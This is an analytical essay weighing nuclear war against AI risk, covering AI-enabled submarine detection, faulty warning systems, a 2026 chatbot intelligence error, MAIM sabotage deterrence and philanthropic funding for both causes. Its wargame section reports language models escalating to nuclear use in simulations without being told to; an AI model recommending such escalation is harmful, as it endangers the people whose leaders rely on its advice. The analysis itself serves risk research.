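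Hardly any of this impatience comes from nuclear war. Bostrom uses a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of dying, nearly all of it from disease and old age. The middle case for nuclear deaths adds about 0.03 percentage points, which would bring the nine-year launch date forward by roughly a month. The result depends on hopes for a cure for ageing, so someone who doubts there will be one, or who cares mainly about future generations, has little reason to adopt his timetable. Bostrom had also planned to analyse which timing minimises existential risk, but he left that for later work that "might never get done", as he says in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

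His practical advice is also more cautious than the 97 per cent figure suggests. He would develop AI quickly until it is capable enough to launch, then perhaps pause for months or a few years, during which researchers could test the actual system. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still considers the paper a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### AI after its arrival, and nuclear danger in a crisis

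AI might remain dangerous after it arrives. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) attributes both kinds of risk to AI. Each advance to a stronger model adds transition risk, and each month in which a capable model is in use adds state risk. Slowing development spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state risk without removing any transition risk. A pause stops transition risk while it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous.

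The state risk from AI could be large. Gan discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to limit each leading company to an existential risk of, for example, 1 per cent a month. One company operating at that limit for a year would create an existential risk of about 11 per cent. If the risk of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, it would take about 24 years to reach the same total, and most nuclear wars would not be existential catastrophes.

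AI's lasting risk would matter even if it were much smaller than the risk on arrival. If AI carried a 3 per cent risk on arrival and 0.05 per cent a year afterwards, the yearly risk would add up to more than the arrival risk over 75 years. People could go on misusing AI to make weapons, for instance, long after they had learned to control it. Anyone who argues for nuclear work because nuclear danger recurs would have to count this recurring AI danger too.

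Nuclear danger varies from year to year. According to *The Precipice*, leaders during the Cuban missile crisis thought there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance of nuclear war. Even a 10 per cent chance is as much risk as would build up over 21 years at 0.5 per cent a year. Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, judged that nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. The danger also changes when another state acquires nuclear weapons. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that could conceivably fight each other, and a tenth would add nine more, though most of these pairs have no serious quarrel.

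When the annual risk of war varies, the chance of avoiding war over a period is the product of each year's chance of avoiding it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 quiet years each have a 0.1 per cent risk and five crisis years each have a 6 per cent risk. The total risk over the 75 years is about 32 per cent, almost the same as with a constant risk of 0.5 per cent a year. But the risk over the next five years would be about 0.5 per cent if they are all quiet and about 27 per cent if they are all crisis years.

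The yearly risk of nuclear war may be much higher than average while rival nuclear powers compete to build advanced AI. This weakens the argument that preventing nuclear war matters little if AI will arrive soon, because that argument multiplies the few years remaining before AI arrives by an average yearly risk.

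## How much of this century's nuclear danger runs through AI?

A race between nuclear powers to build advanced AI is only one way in which AI could make nuclear war more likely. AI could also make hidden weapons easier to find, change how leaders read a warning, and leave them less time to think. If these effects are large, the two dangers are partly one, and some work on AI is also work on nuclear war. The overlap can be defined as

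share of nuclear risk owed to AI = (risk with AI − risk without AI) / risk with AI

If the chance of a nuclear war this century is 20 per cent with AI and would be 12 per cent without it, AI accounts for 8 of the 20 points, or 40 per cent. The share is negative if AI makes nuclear war less likely overall. If AI lowered the chance from 12 to 9 per cent, the share would be minus 3 divided by 9, or minus 33 per cent.

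Nobody can observe how this century would go without AI, so any estimate of AI's share of the nuclear danger depends on how likely one considers each route from AI to nuclear war.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

States protect their second-strike capability largely by hiding weapons. A submarine leaves faint traces in a noisy ocean, and a missile launcher on the road can look much like any other large truck. Machine learning is good at finding faint patterns, so it might locate both by combining satellite pictures, drone footage, sonar and intercepted signals. An article from the World Economic Forum (2018) warned that a state that thinks a rival can see everything may fear that it could no longer strike back, and will scramble to restore the balance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also think advanced AI might find submarines and mobile launchers.

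An attacker would have to find nearly all of a state's nuclear-armed submarines at once. If the state has five at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of tracking each one, the chance of tracking all five is only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). To be 95 per cent sure of tracking all five, the attacker needs about a 99 per cent chance for each, and then has to sink them before any can fire. This calculation somewhat understates the danger because it assumes that the chances of tracking each submarine are independent, when a method that reveals one might well reveal the rest.

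The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. But as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. This route probably matters most for states with small arsenals, which would lose the ability to retaliate after losing fewer weapons.

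### Warnings and advice

AI can affect a nuclear decision without having the power to launch weapons, for example by sorting sensor data, summarising intelligence or suggesting what an enemy is planning.

Even an excellent warning system would give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. If the chance of a nuclear attack were 1 in 1,000 a year, and a system caught every attack but also gave one false alarm a year, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If AI cut the false alarms to one a decade, about 99 in 100 alarms would still be false. Leaders would act on more false alarms than before if the improvement made them more than ten times as likely to act on each one.

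There is some evidence that people trust AI too readily. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using language models relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Another problem is that the makers of an AI nuclear warning system would have plenty of data from peacetime but hardly any from real nuclear crises. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes this gap as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in such systems.

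An incident in spring 2026 shows how an AI error can spread. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and it misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report, which made it look like ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying evidence and stopped the operation.

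Biddle (2026) suggests in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. That seems much too strong. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but many decisions separate a boarding from a nuclear exchange, and a human check worked. The incident is better evidence that an AI error can become more convincing as it passes through an organisation.

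In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin argue that today's AI systems could cause a nuclear war even while people make every decision. They say the systems could overload leaders and amplify weaknesses in human judgement, such as psychic numbing, in which concern for victims fails to grow with their number.

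Slovic and Lin cite an experiment that asked nearly 3,000 American adults to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but could end sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. Support was 31.6 per cent among those offered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent among those offered one that would kill 2 million. When the researchers then showed people both options together, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one of the two weapons rose to 40 per cent. Everyone had received explicit casualty estimates, so giving leaders more accurate information would not by itself correct the problem.

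But that experiment involved no AI, and it surveyed members of the public rather than presidents with advisers. It supports the claim that people judge mass death badly, though it does not show how much AI would worsen their judgement.

Governments have said little about how much AI they will allow in nuclear command and control. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) that he knows of no standing Pentagon guidance on the subject. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 to keep launch decisions in human hands, but Slovic and Lin are concerned about everything that reaches those humans before they decide.

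### Faster crises and false information

Automation also speeds up the fighting. If one side's machines can find and hit targets within minutes, a rival that deliberates for long may lose its weapons, so each government has reason to decide faster. Rendall and colleagues worry that this could lead to machines making launch decisions, particularly in weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which could partly automate retaliation, is a precedent.

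During the fighting between India and Pakistan on 10 May 2025, AI-generated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated on social media with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields, according to the Irregular Warfare Center. The Center believes the fakes could easily have prolonged the conflict, but the two governments agreed to a ceasefire that same day. A forgery aimed at a few officials with minutes to decide might be more dangerous than one that millions of people see.

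AI may also make it harder to judge who would win a war. Spies can count missiles, but they can't easily count the military value of software, and a secret cyberattack might have disabled weapons that their owner still trusts. Fearon showed in 1995 why this matters. Treat whatever two states are fighting over as worth 1. Each will accept a peaceful split if its share is at least

chance of winning − cost of fighting

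Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1, and each expects losses of 0.1 from a war. If both think they have a 50 per cent chance of winning, each will need at least 0.4 to settle, and a peaceful split is possible because those demands total 0.8. If AI leads both to think they have a 70 per cent chance, each will need at least 0.6, and no split can satisfy them because the demands total 1.2.

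In an all-out nuclear war, each side would lose more than it could possibly win, so even wildly optimistic governments should prefer a deal. Governments that misjudge AI are therefore more likely to start a conventional war that later escalates than to start a nuclear war deliberately.

### Attacking a rival's AI before it is finished

The most direct connection between the two dangers is that a state might attack another to stop it from building superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to deny AI's advantages to a rival or to secure them for themselves. The temptation can be written as a comparison. An attack looks worthwhile to a leader if

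chance the rival gains dominance × fraction of that chance the attack removes × harm of domination > chance the attack starts a nuclear war × harm of nuclear war

Suppose a leader thinks the rival has a 30 per cent chance of achieving dominance, expects an attack to halve that chance, and considers domination as bad as nuclear war. The attack then looks worthwhile if its chance of starting a nuclear war is below 15 per cent. If the leader considers nuclear war three times as bad as domination, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. If the leader considers them equally bad but thinks the rival has only a 2 per cent chance of dominance, the threshold is 1 per cent.

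Rendall and colleagues suggest that leaders might hold back because they may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or because cyberattacks might not work. They also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's ostensibly harmless research. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that an obvious acceleration in a rival's AI could change minds. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China and the United States might fight over anyway.

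Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states could turn this temptation into a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They predict a balance they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, in which a state that tries to dominate the world with AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes "mutual assured destruction", in which nuclear states deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but under MAIM rivals would disable a project before it succeeds.

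*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage that could start with cyberattacks and tampering with AI models and, in extreme cases, extend to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The precedents it cites include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Neither target had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so both cases are poor guides to sabotage between the United States and China.

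Critics doubt that the threat is believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too uncertain to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on how hard that progress is to observe. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that AI might improve itself within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react, and that the prospect of losing its AI project may not deter a determined state.

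Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most forecasts give rivals months or years to respond. They would treat fully autonomous AI research as the main warning sign. They argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold, pointing out that nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the United States would have to be to bring a nuclear response. They also think AI projects are easy to disrupt for now, because the biggest data centres use too much power and produce too much heat to be easily put underground, and most AI companies have lax security.

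Hendrycks and Khoja's best point is that many objections to MAIM are really objections to racing. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. But the proposal lowers nuclear risk only if milder sabotage works. If companies protect their models and spread out their data centres, a rival may have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting projects in ways that look like escalation, yet companies need strong security to keep criminals and spies from stealing dangerous models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) likewise think that well-protected projects would make threats of sabotage unstable.

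Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer states not to race at all. They set out the usual case for racing as a game in which each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The points only rank the outcomes, but they help show how the danger of war changes the game. If any race takes more than 1 point on average from each state, through war or loss of control, a state does better not to race, provided it trusts the other to hold back. If the other races anyway, joining in is still worth 2 points more than staying out, assuming the second racer adds no further danger. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether each state can check what the other is doing.

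Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest making the United States resilient enough to cope with a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A government that expects to survive a rival's lead in AI has less reason to start a war over it.

### Language models in wargames

In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from peaceful messages to nuclear strikes. The simulations began with either calm, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to build up arms. In rare cases, models used nuclear weapons. The model most inclined to violence was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to make it helpful and safe, so it would be an unwise choice for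 a military adviser.

Newer models have not been reliably peaceful either. In early 2026, researchers at King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each lead a nuclear-armed country in simulated Cold War-style standoffs. According to Transcend (2026), nobody told the models to escalate or win at all costs. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives the same figure.

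That figure counts any use of a nuclear weapon, however limited. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* says that in simulated crises the models did not automatically move to all-out war, and that the crises most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage.

The design of the King's College game probably pushed it towards escalation too. The game included accidents, in which an action went further than the model had chosen and only that model knew this was unintended. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that these accidents could only make matters worse and began only once the game had reached the nuclear level. If, for illustration, each turn at that level had a 10 per cent chance of an accident, about 65 per cent of games with ten such turns would contain at least one.

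Neither study can show how likely real leaders are to start a nuclear war. A model has nothing at stake in a simulation, and it may write what a thriller character would do, based on its training data. Without human players under the same rules, we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game. The studies are more useful as warnings to a government considering using a chatbot for advice in a crisis, since they show that a model can recommend nuclear use without being told to be aggressive. Even that evidence dates quickly, because AI companies have already replaced all three models in the 2026 study.

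### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

Better software might have prevented some past scares. Sunlight reflected off clouds caused the false alarm that Petrov doubted, and a system that compared several kinds of sensors might have caught the error. In 1995, a program could have matched the research rocket within seconds to the notice Russia had already received. The case for using AI this way is stronger when it helps people reject an alarm than when it is used to confirm an attack.

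AI could also make arms control easier. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could help monitor agreements and might help states make binding commitments, which they now find hard to do. A state that can count its rival's launchers in satellite images has less reason to assume the worst. But the same images could help it destroy those launchers, so whether better surveillance makes the world safer depends partly on whether the weapons can still move and hide between inspections.

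Defenders can use AI too. It could help submarines avoid detection or protect the communications that leaders need after an attack, and a leader who is confident of being able to retaliate later has less reason to launch immediately. AI advisers might also be less subject to fear, pride and exhaustion than human ones. In the survey that Slovic and Lin describe, seeing a smaller strike beside the larger one changed many people's minds about killing 2 million civilians, which hints at what good advice could do. But it also made some people more willing to use a nuclear weapon, so an adviser that offers only strike options could do harm. It would need to present the option of not using nuclear weapons, and the famine that might follow their use, just as clearly.

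Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, because an enemy may doubt that a human leader would order millions of deaths but cannot persuade a machine to ignore its instructions. Automation might therefore strengthen deterrence in ordinary times. But it would also remove the chance that somebody like Petrov decides an alarm is false, so a small fall in deliberate attacks could come with a rise in accidental wars.

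Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND volume, argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable, on the grounds that the most dangerous time will be the period before advanced AI, when nobody knows who is ahead. Later, rapid economic growth might leave countries with less to fight over. These benefits could be larger than all the others combined, but governments would have to get through the race first.

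### Putting numbers on the share

The table expresses three views of these effects as shares of this century's nuclear danger. Its numbers are all guesses, chosen to show how the calculation works. Every row starts from an assumed 12 per cent chance of nuclear war this century without AI.

| View | Risk AI adds | Risk AI removes | Risk with AI | Share owed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI mostly helps | 1 point | 4 points | 9% | −33% |
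| AI does a little harm | 3 points | 1 point | 14% | 14% |
| The race is very dangerous | 12 points | 4 points | 20% | 40% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributed 67 per cent of catastrophic risk to AI, assuming rapid progress. That figure also covers engineered diseases and machines that escape control, so it is not AI's share of nuclear risk alone.

The net share can understate how far work on AI could reduce the risk. In the last row, AI accounts for 40 per cent of the risk. But if governments could block every harmful effect of AI and keep the benefits, the risk would fall from 20 to 8 per cent, a cut of 60 per cent.

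Adding up separate estimates for each route has the opposite fault, because it can count the same war twice. Some wars might require two routes, such as an AI race that creates a crisis and a faulty AI warning that turns the crisis into a nuclear exchange. Either ending the race or fixing the warning would prevent such a war, so both estimates would include it.

AI's share of the nuclear danger also depends on which alternative world we compare ours with. If the alternative is a world that never invented machine learning, the share includes the effects of chatbots that armies already use. A funder deciding what to do now may care more about a world in which AI stops at its 2026 level, or one in which it keeps improving without a race. The last comparison is probably the most useful, since governments could at least try to prevent the race.

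Of the harmful routes, the AI race could probably raise the risk most, because it gives states a motive to attack rather than just another way to make mistakes. It is also the most speculative, since it requires leaders to believe that a rival is close to dominance and that force could stop that rival. AI is already giving faulty advice, but so far this has caused only a false report and a cancelled boarding.

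### If the nuclear war comes first

A nuclear war could also change the danger from AI. Advanced AI needs chip factories, huge data centres and a lot of electricity, and a large war could destroy or cut off much of this. Even a conventional war over Taiwan could cut off access to chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could already block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

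A delay would help if people used it to make AI safer. In 2022, specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 per cent. Assuming that safety research lowers this risk by a tenth each year, a war that delayed AI by ten years without slowing the research would reduce it to about 1 per cent. If the war slowed the research to a quarter of its normal pace, the risk would fall only to about 2.3 per cent. If research stopped and the survivors distrusted one another enough to take 50 per cent more risk, it would rise to 4.5 per cent.

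Even in the best of these cases, people alive today would lose far more than they gained. Cutting the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points would save about 160 million of them on average, and a war that killed 2 billion would take more than twelve times as many lives. For the long-term future, the gain could exceed the loss, because cutting extinction risk by 2 points would outweigh a war that destroyed only 1 per cent of the future's value. But that reduction depends on safety research continuing undisturbed through a nuclear war, which is hard to believe. The researchers work in many of the same cities as the people building AI, and governments at war would probably want weapons from them first.

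A nuclear crisis that stopped short of war could make governments more or less willing to cooperate on AI. The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests, both in 1963, but after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped exchanging data under New START. Two governments that had just threatened each other with nuclear weapons might see the need for rules on AI, or they might refuse to let inspectors near their data centres and give the military more control over AI companies. The second response would make the AI race more secretive and leave less time for testing.

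### Should the two dangers be ranked at all?

When the dangers overlap, their ranking depends on which one the shared deaths are counted under. In the middle case for people alive today, nuclear war accounts for 160 million expected deaths and AI for 190 million. If 40 per cent of the nuclear deaths come from wars that would not happen without AI, and the AI figure does not already include them, counting them under AI instead leaves 96 million under nuclear war and 254 million under AI. Expected deaths from AI then go from 1.2 times those from nuclear war to 2.6 times, without any change in the underlying risks.

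What a funder can actually buy is a project, and a project may reduce both dangers:

expected lives saved = (cut in nuclear risk × nuclear deaths) + (cut in AI risk × AI deaths)

The next table compares three imaginary projects of equal cost, using the middle case's average of 2 billion deaths in a nuclear catastrophe and 3.2 billion in an AI catastrophe. The cuts are in percentage points.

| Project | Cut in nuclear risk | Cut in AI risk | Expected lives saved |
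|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear work only | 0.2 | None | 4 million |
| AI safety work only | None | 0.15 | 4.8 million |
| Slowing the AI race | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.2 million |

Slowing the race saves the most lives, but the first project reduces nuclear risk more and the second reduces AI risk more. A foundation with separate nuclear and AI programmes could therefore reject it in both.

Ranking the causes still makes sense for work that affects only one of them. A better hotline between India and Pakistan does nothing to make an AI system follow its makers' intentions, and a method for detecting deception in AI systems would do little about artillery on the Korean border. Someone choosing a career usually has to learn one field or the other. If AI's share of nuclear risk is 40 per cent, the remaining 60 per cent comes from wars that could happen even if AI never became more capable.

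## Why did donors leave nuclear security, and does that make nuclear work a better buy?

Donors use "nuclear security" loosely to mean work outside the weapons programmes that makes nuclear war, nuclear terrorism or the spread of nuclear weapons less likely. Private funding for it was never large, and has probably fallen by a third or more since the late 2010s. Over the same period, donors worried about AI began giving hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The money that left nuclear security mostly did not go to AI. Whether the decline makes nuclear work a better buy depends on whether government spending counts as part of the same field.

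### A retreat that began in the 1980s

The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994, according to figures from a former MacArthur Foundation official cited in *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025). The W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations left the field in the 2000s. Some donors thought arms control had stalled, others turned to terrorism and civil wars, and many analysts doubted that private money had done much to end the Cold War. AI safety barely existed as a cause at the time, so it can't explain these departures.

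MacArthur stayed much longer. It set up a peace and security programme in 1984 and then made about 2,000 nuclear grants worth roughly $550 million, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. In 2015 it turned this work into a "Big Bet", its name for a time-limited programme with a very ambitious goal. This one aimed to end production of material that can fuel nuclear weapons and to eliminate existing stocks.

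By 2020 MacArthur had spent $100 million on the bet, and its outside evaluator, ORS Impact, reported mixed results. The grantees had developed credible policies, helped keep governments talking and contributed to small reductions in nuclear material. But the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* says the evaluation found no "line-of-sight" to a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025, or to a negotiated deal on weapons material by 2030. According to Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who worked on the programme, MacArthur announced its closure in February 2021. MacArthur gave a final $30 million and stopped making nuclear grants in 2023. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the first $21.3 million of this went to 28 organisations. The largest share, $9.2 million, was for keeping nuclear dialogues going.

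The Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of foundation grants, gives some idea of how the donors' exit affected the field. A 2022 forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists the database's yearly totals up to 2021.

| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
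| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Funding fell by $50 million between 2018 and 2020, before MacArthur announced its exit. That drop is more than three times what MacArthur gave in an average year, so its exit can't explain the whole decline. Part of the decline may come from how grants are recorded. If the database counts a four-year grant entirely in the year it was awarded, a few large grants can make funding appear to rise and then fall sharply. The 2021 figure may also be too low, since donors often report late.

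*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) gives a safer figure from the same database, an average of about $47 million a year for nuclear philanthropy, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million. Without MacArthur, that leaves $32 million, close to the $30 million that 80,000 Hours uses. Six people on Metaculus, in *How much philanthropic funding will go to nuclear issues in 2025?* (2022), gave a median forecast of $17.6 million for 2025, but six forecasts made three years ahead are weak evidence that the total fell that far.

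### Did the money go to AI?

MacArthur's reasons for leaving had nothing to do with AI. Its other big bets at the time were climate change, criminal justice and Nigeria. Even if it had moved its entire nuclear budget of $15 million a year to AI safety, that would be about 4 per cent of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI safety in 2025.

Coefficient Giving comes closest to being a donor that moved from nuclear work to other risks. Between 2017 and 2020 it granted about $11 million for research on nuclear winter and on growing food afterwards, most of it to Rutgers University, where Xia and Robock work. It later raised its standard for grants, concentrated on AI safety and engineered disease, and did not replace the funding MacArthur had withdrawn. But its nuclear grants had averaged under $3 million a year, less than 1 per cent of its 2025 commitments to AI safety.

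Other donors fund both fields. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has a team for each and directed over $50 million in total in 2025, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are mostly technology entrepreneurs, has researched both. The Carnegie Corporation of New York never left nuclear security. It has given about $180 million to reduce nuclear dangers since 1983 and now calls itself the field's largest philanthropic funder.

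The growth of AI safety funding came overwhelmingly from people who had never been major nuclear donors. AI is more likely to have attracted new donors who might otherwise have funded nuclear work than to have drawn away existing ones. A donor who became rich in technology and wanted to prevent global catastrophes in the 2010s could have chosen either cause, and most of those who gave on a large scale chose AI. Nuclear groups therefore lost potential new donors just as their old ones were leaving.

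### The FTX collapse and the partial recovery

For a few months it looked as if new donors would cover most of MacArthur's share. Founders Pledge paid Toma, who ran an association of peace and security funders at the time, to find out how large the gap would be. According to Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*, about $7 million could go to other causes if MacArthur's exit turned out to endanger nothing important. Toma expected Longview to give around $10 million a year, which would reduce the shortfall after 2023 to about $5 million.

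That $10 million was to come from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, five months after Toma's report. Longview had already hired Carl Robichaud, who used to run Carnegie's nuclear grants, but it had only about $500,000 to give to nuclear policy in 2023. Instead of the expected $5 million a year, the shortfall was now more than $14 million.

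Funding began to recover partially in April 2025. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported that Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge and the peace organisation PAX sapiens would distribute the $10.2 million over two years. Their Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 applications in its first round. In January 2026 it awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). A Swedish funder, the Global Challenges Foundation, has since joined. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) offered grants of up to $1 million, with applications due in May 2026 and decisions expected late in the year.

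The consortium's budget is about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give, and some of it comes from Carnegie, which already funded nuclear work. *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) lists Carnegie's eight grants in the consortium's first round, which add up to $2.99 million, or 55 per cent of the round. Unless Carnegie would otherwise have spent that money outside the nuclear field, the other members' $2.45 million is a better measure of how much the consortium added to nuclear funding.

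### AI safety funding in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover technical research, security and training people for the field. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, enough to fund nuclear philanthropy at its recent level for nearly 12 years. One new organisation, Resolution, received $160 million for alignment research, more than five times what all donors give to nuclear work in a year.

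Commitments are larger than yearly spending because some grants cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, received a grant of more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI received $68 million over three. But Coefficient Giving is only one funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists several other funders of a single AI safety group, which secured as much in 2025 as the entire nuclear field receives in a typical year. Some of that money came from Coefficient Giving, so adding the two totals would count that part twice.

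The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company OpenAI, could become just as large a donor. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor promised at least $1 billion over a year, as an early part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience". Only some of the billion would go to AI safety, because AI resilience shares it with three other programmes (life sciences, jobs and community grants) and covers biosecurity and children's use of AI as well as the safety of AI models. If the foundation divided the money evenly among the four programmes, and then evenly among the three areas of AI resilience, model safety would receive about $83 million. The foundation's record is also short. OpenAI's nonprofit gave away just $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

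These figures undermine the argument, made for years by people who put AI first, that AI is the more neglected danger. That was probably true when they began making the argument, but by 2026 a single donor was committing over thirty times as much to AI safety as all philanthropists gave to nuclear security.

### Is philanthropy a small part of a large field?

Under the scale, tractability and neglectedness framework, halving a field's spending doubles the value of the next dollar, provided each doubling of spending removes the same share of the danger. If philanthropy provides all of the field's funding, this is a reasonable argument for treating MacArthur's exit as an opportunity.

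Grilo argues that philanthropy is only a small part of the field's funding. He started from an old 80,000 Hours estimate that the world spends between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on preventing nuclear war, and calculated an average of $4.04 billion. If all $47 million of philanthropy disappeared, the total would fall by only 1.2 per cent. The loss of MacArthur's $15 million is smaller still. The table shows how much that loss would raise the value of the next dollar under three different counts of spending.

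| Spending counted | Total with MacArthur | Total without | Rise in value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy only | $47 million | $32 million | 47% |
| 80,000 Hours' current estimate | $1 billion | $985 million | 1.5% |
| Grilo's estimate | $4.04 billion | $4.025 billion | 0.4% |

None of these totals includes the cost of the weapons. The nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on their arsenals in 2025, including $69.2 billion by the United States, according to estimates by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) reported in ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026). Campaigners often compare such sums with the philanthropic budget, and Toma does too, using an American figure of $63.4 billion. The comparison is of little use for judging neglectedness, because a new missile doesn't do the same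 job as a crisis hotline. Someone who believes deterrence prevents nuclear war could reasonably count some of the weapons budget as spending on prevention. Even then, much of the money replaces or expands arsenals that could already deter an attack.

Government spending on reducing the risk is a better comparison. Much of the American share goes through the Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation programme, which pays for detectors, tracks down loose nuclear material and develops ways to verify treaties. *Cutting Nuclear Nonproliferation Funding Will Undermine U.S. National Security* (Hinderstein, 2025) describes how Congress moved $185 million in March 2025 from this programme to the one that builds and maintains American warheads. The transfer was twelve times MacArthur's average yearly giving. If we accept Grilo's broad count, cuts by Congress are therefore a much greater concern than MacArthur's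 departure.

Whether the broad count is right depends on what a donor wants to fund. No foundation could replace the national laboratories that build detectors. But governments are unlikely to pay people to criticize their own nuclear plans, and they can't easily host unofficial talks with a rival when official ones have broken down. Philanthropy pays for much of this work, so losing donors could leave the work badly short of money even if total spending on nuclear risk reduction hardly changed.

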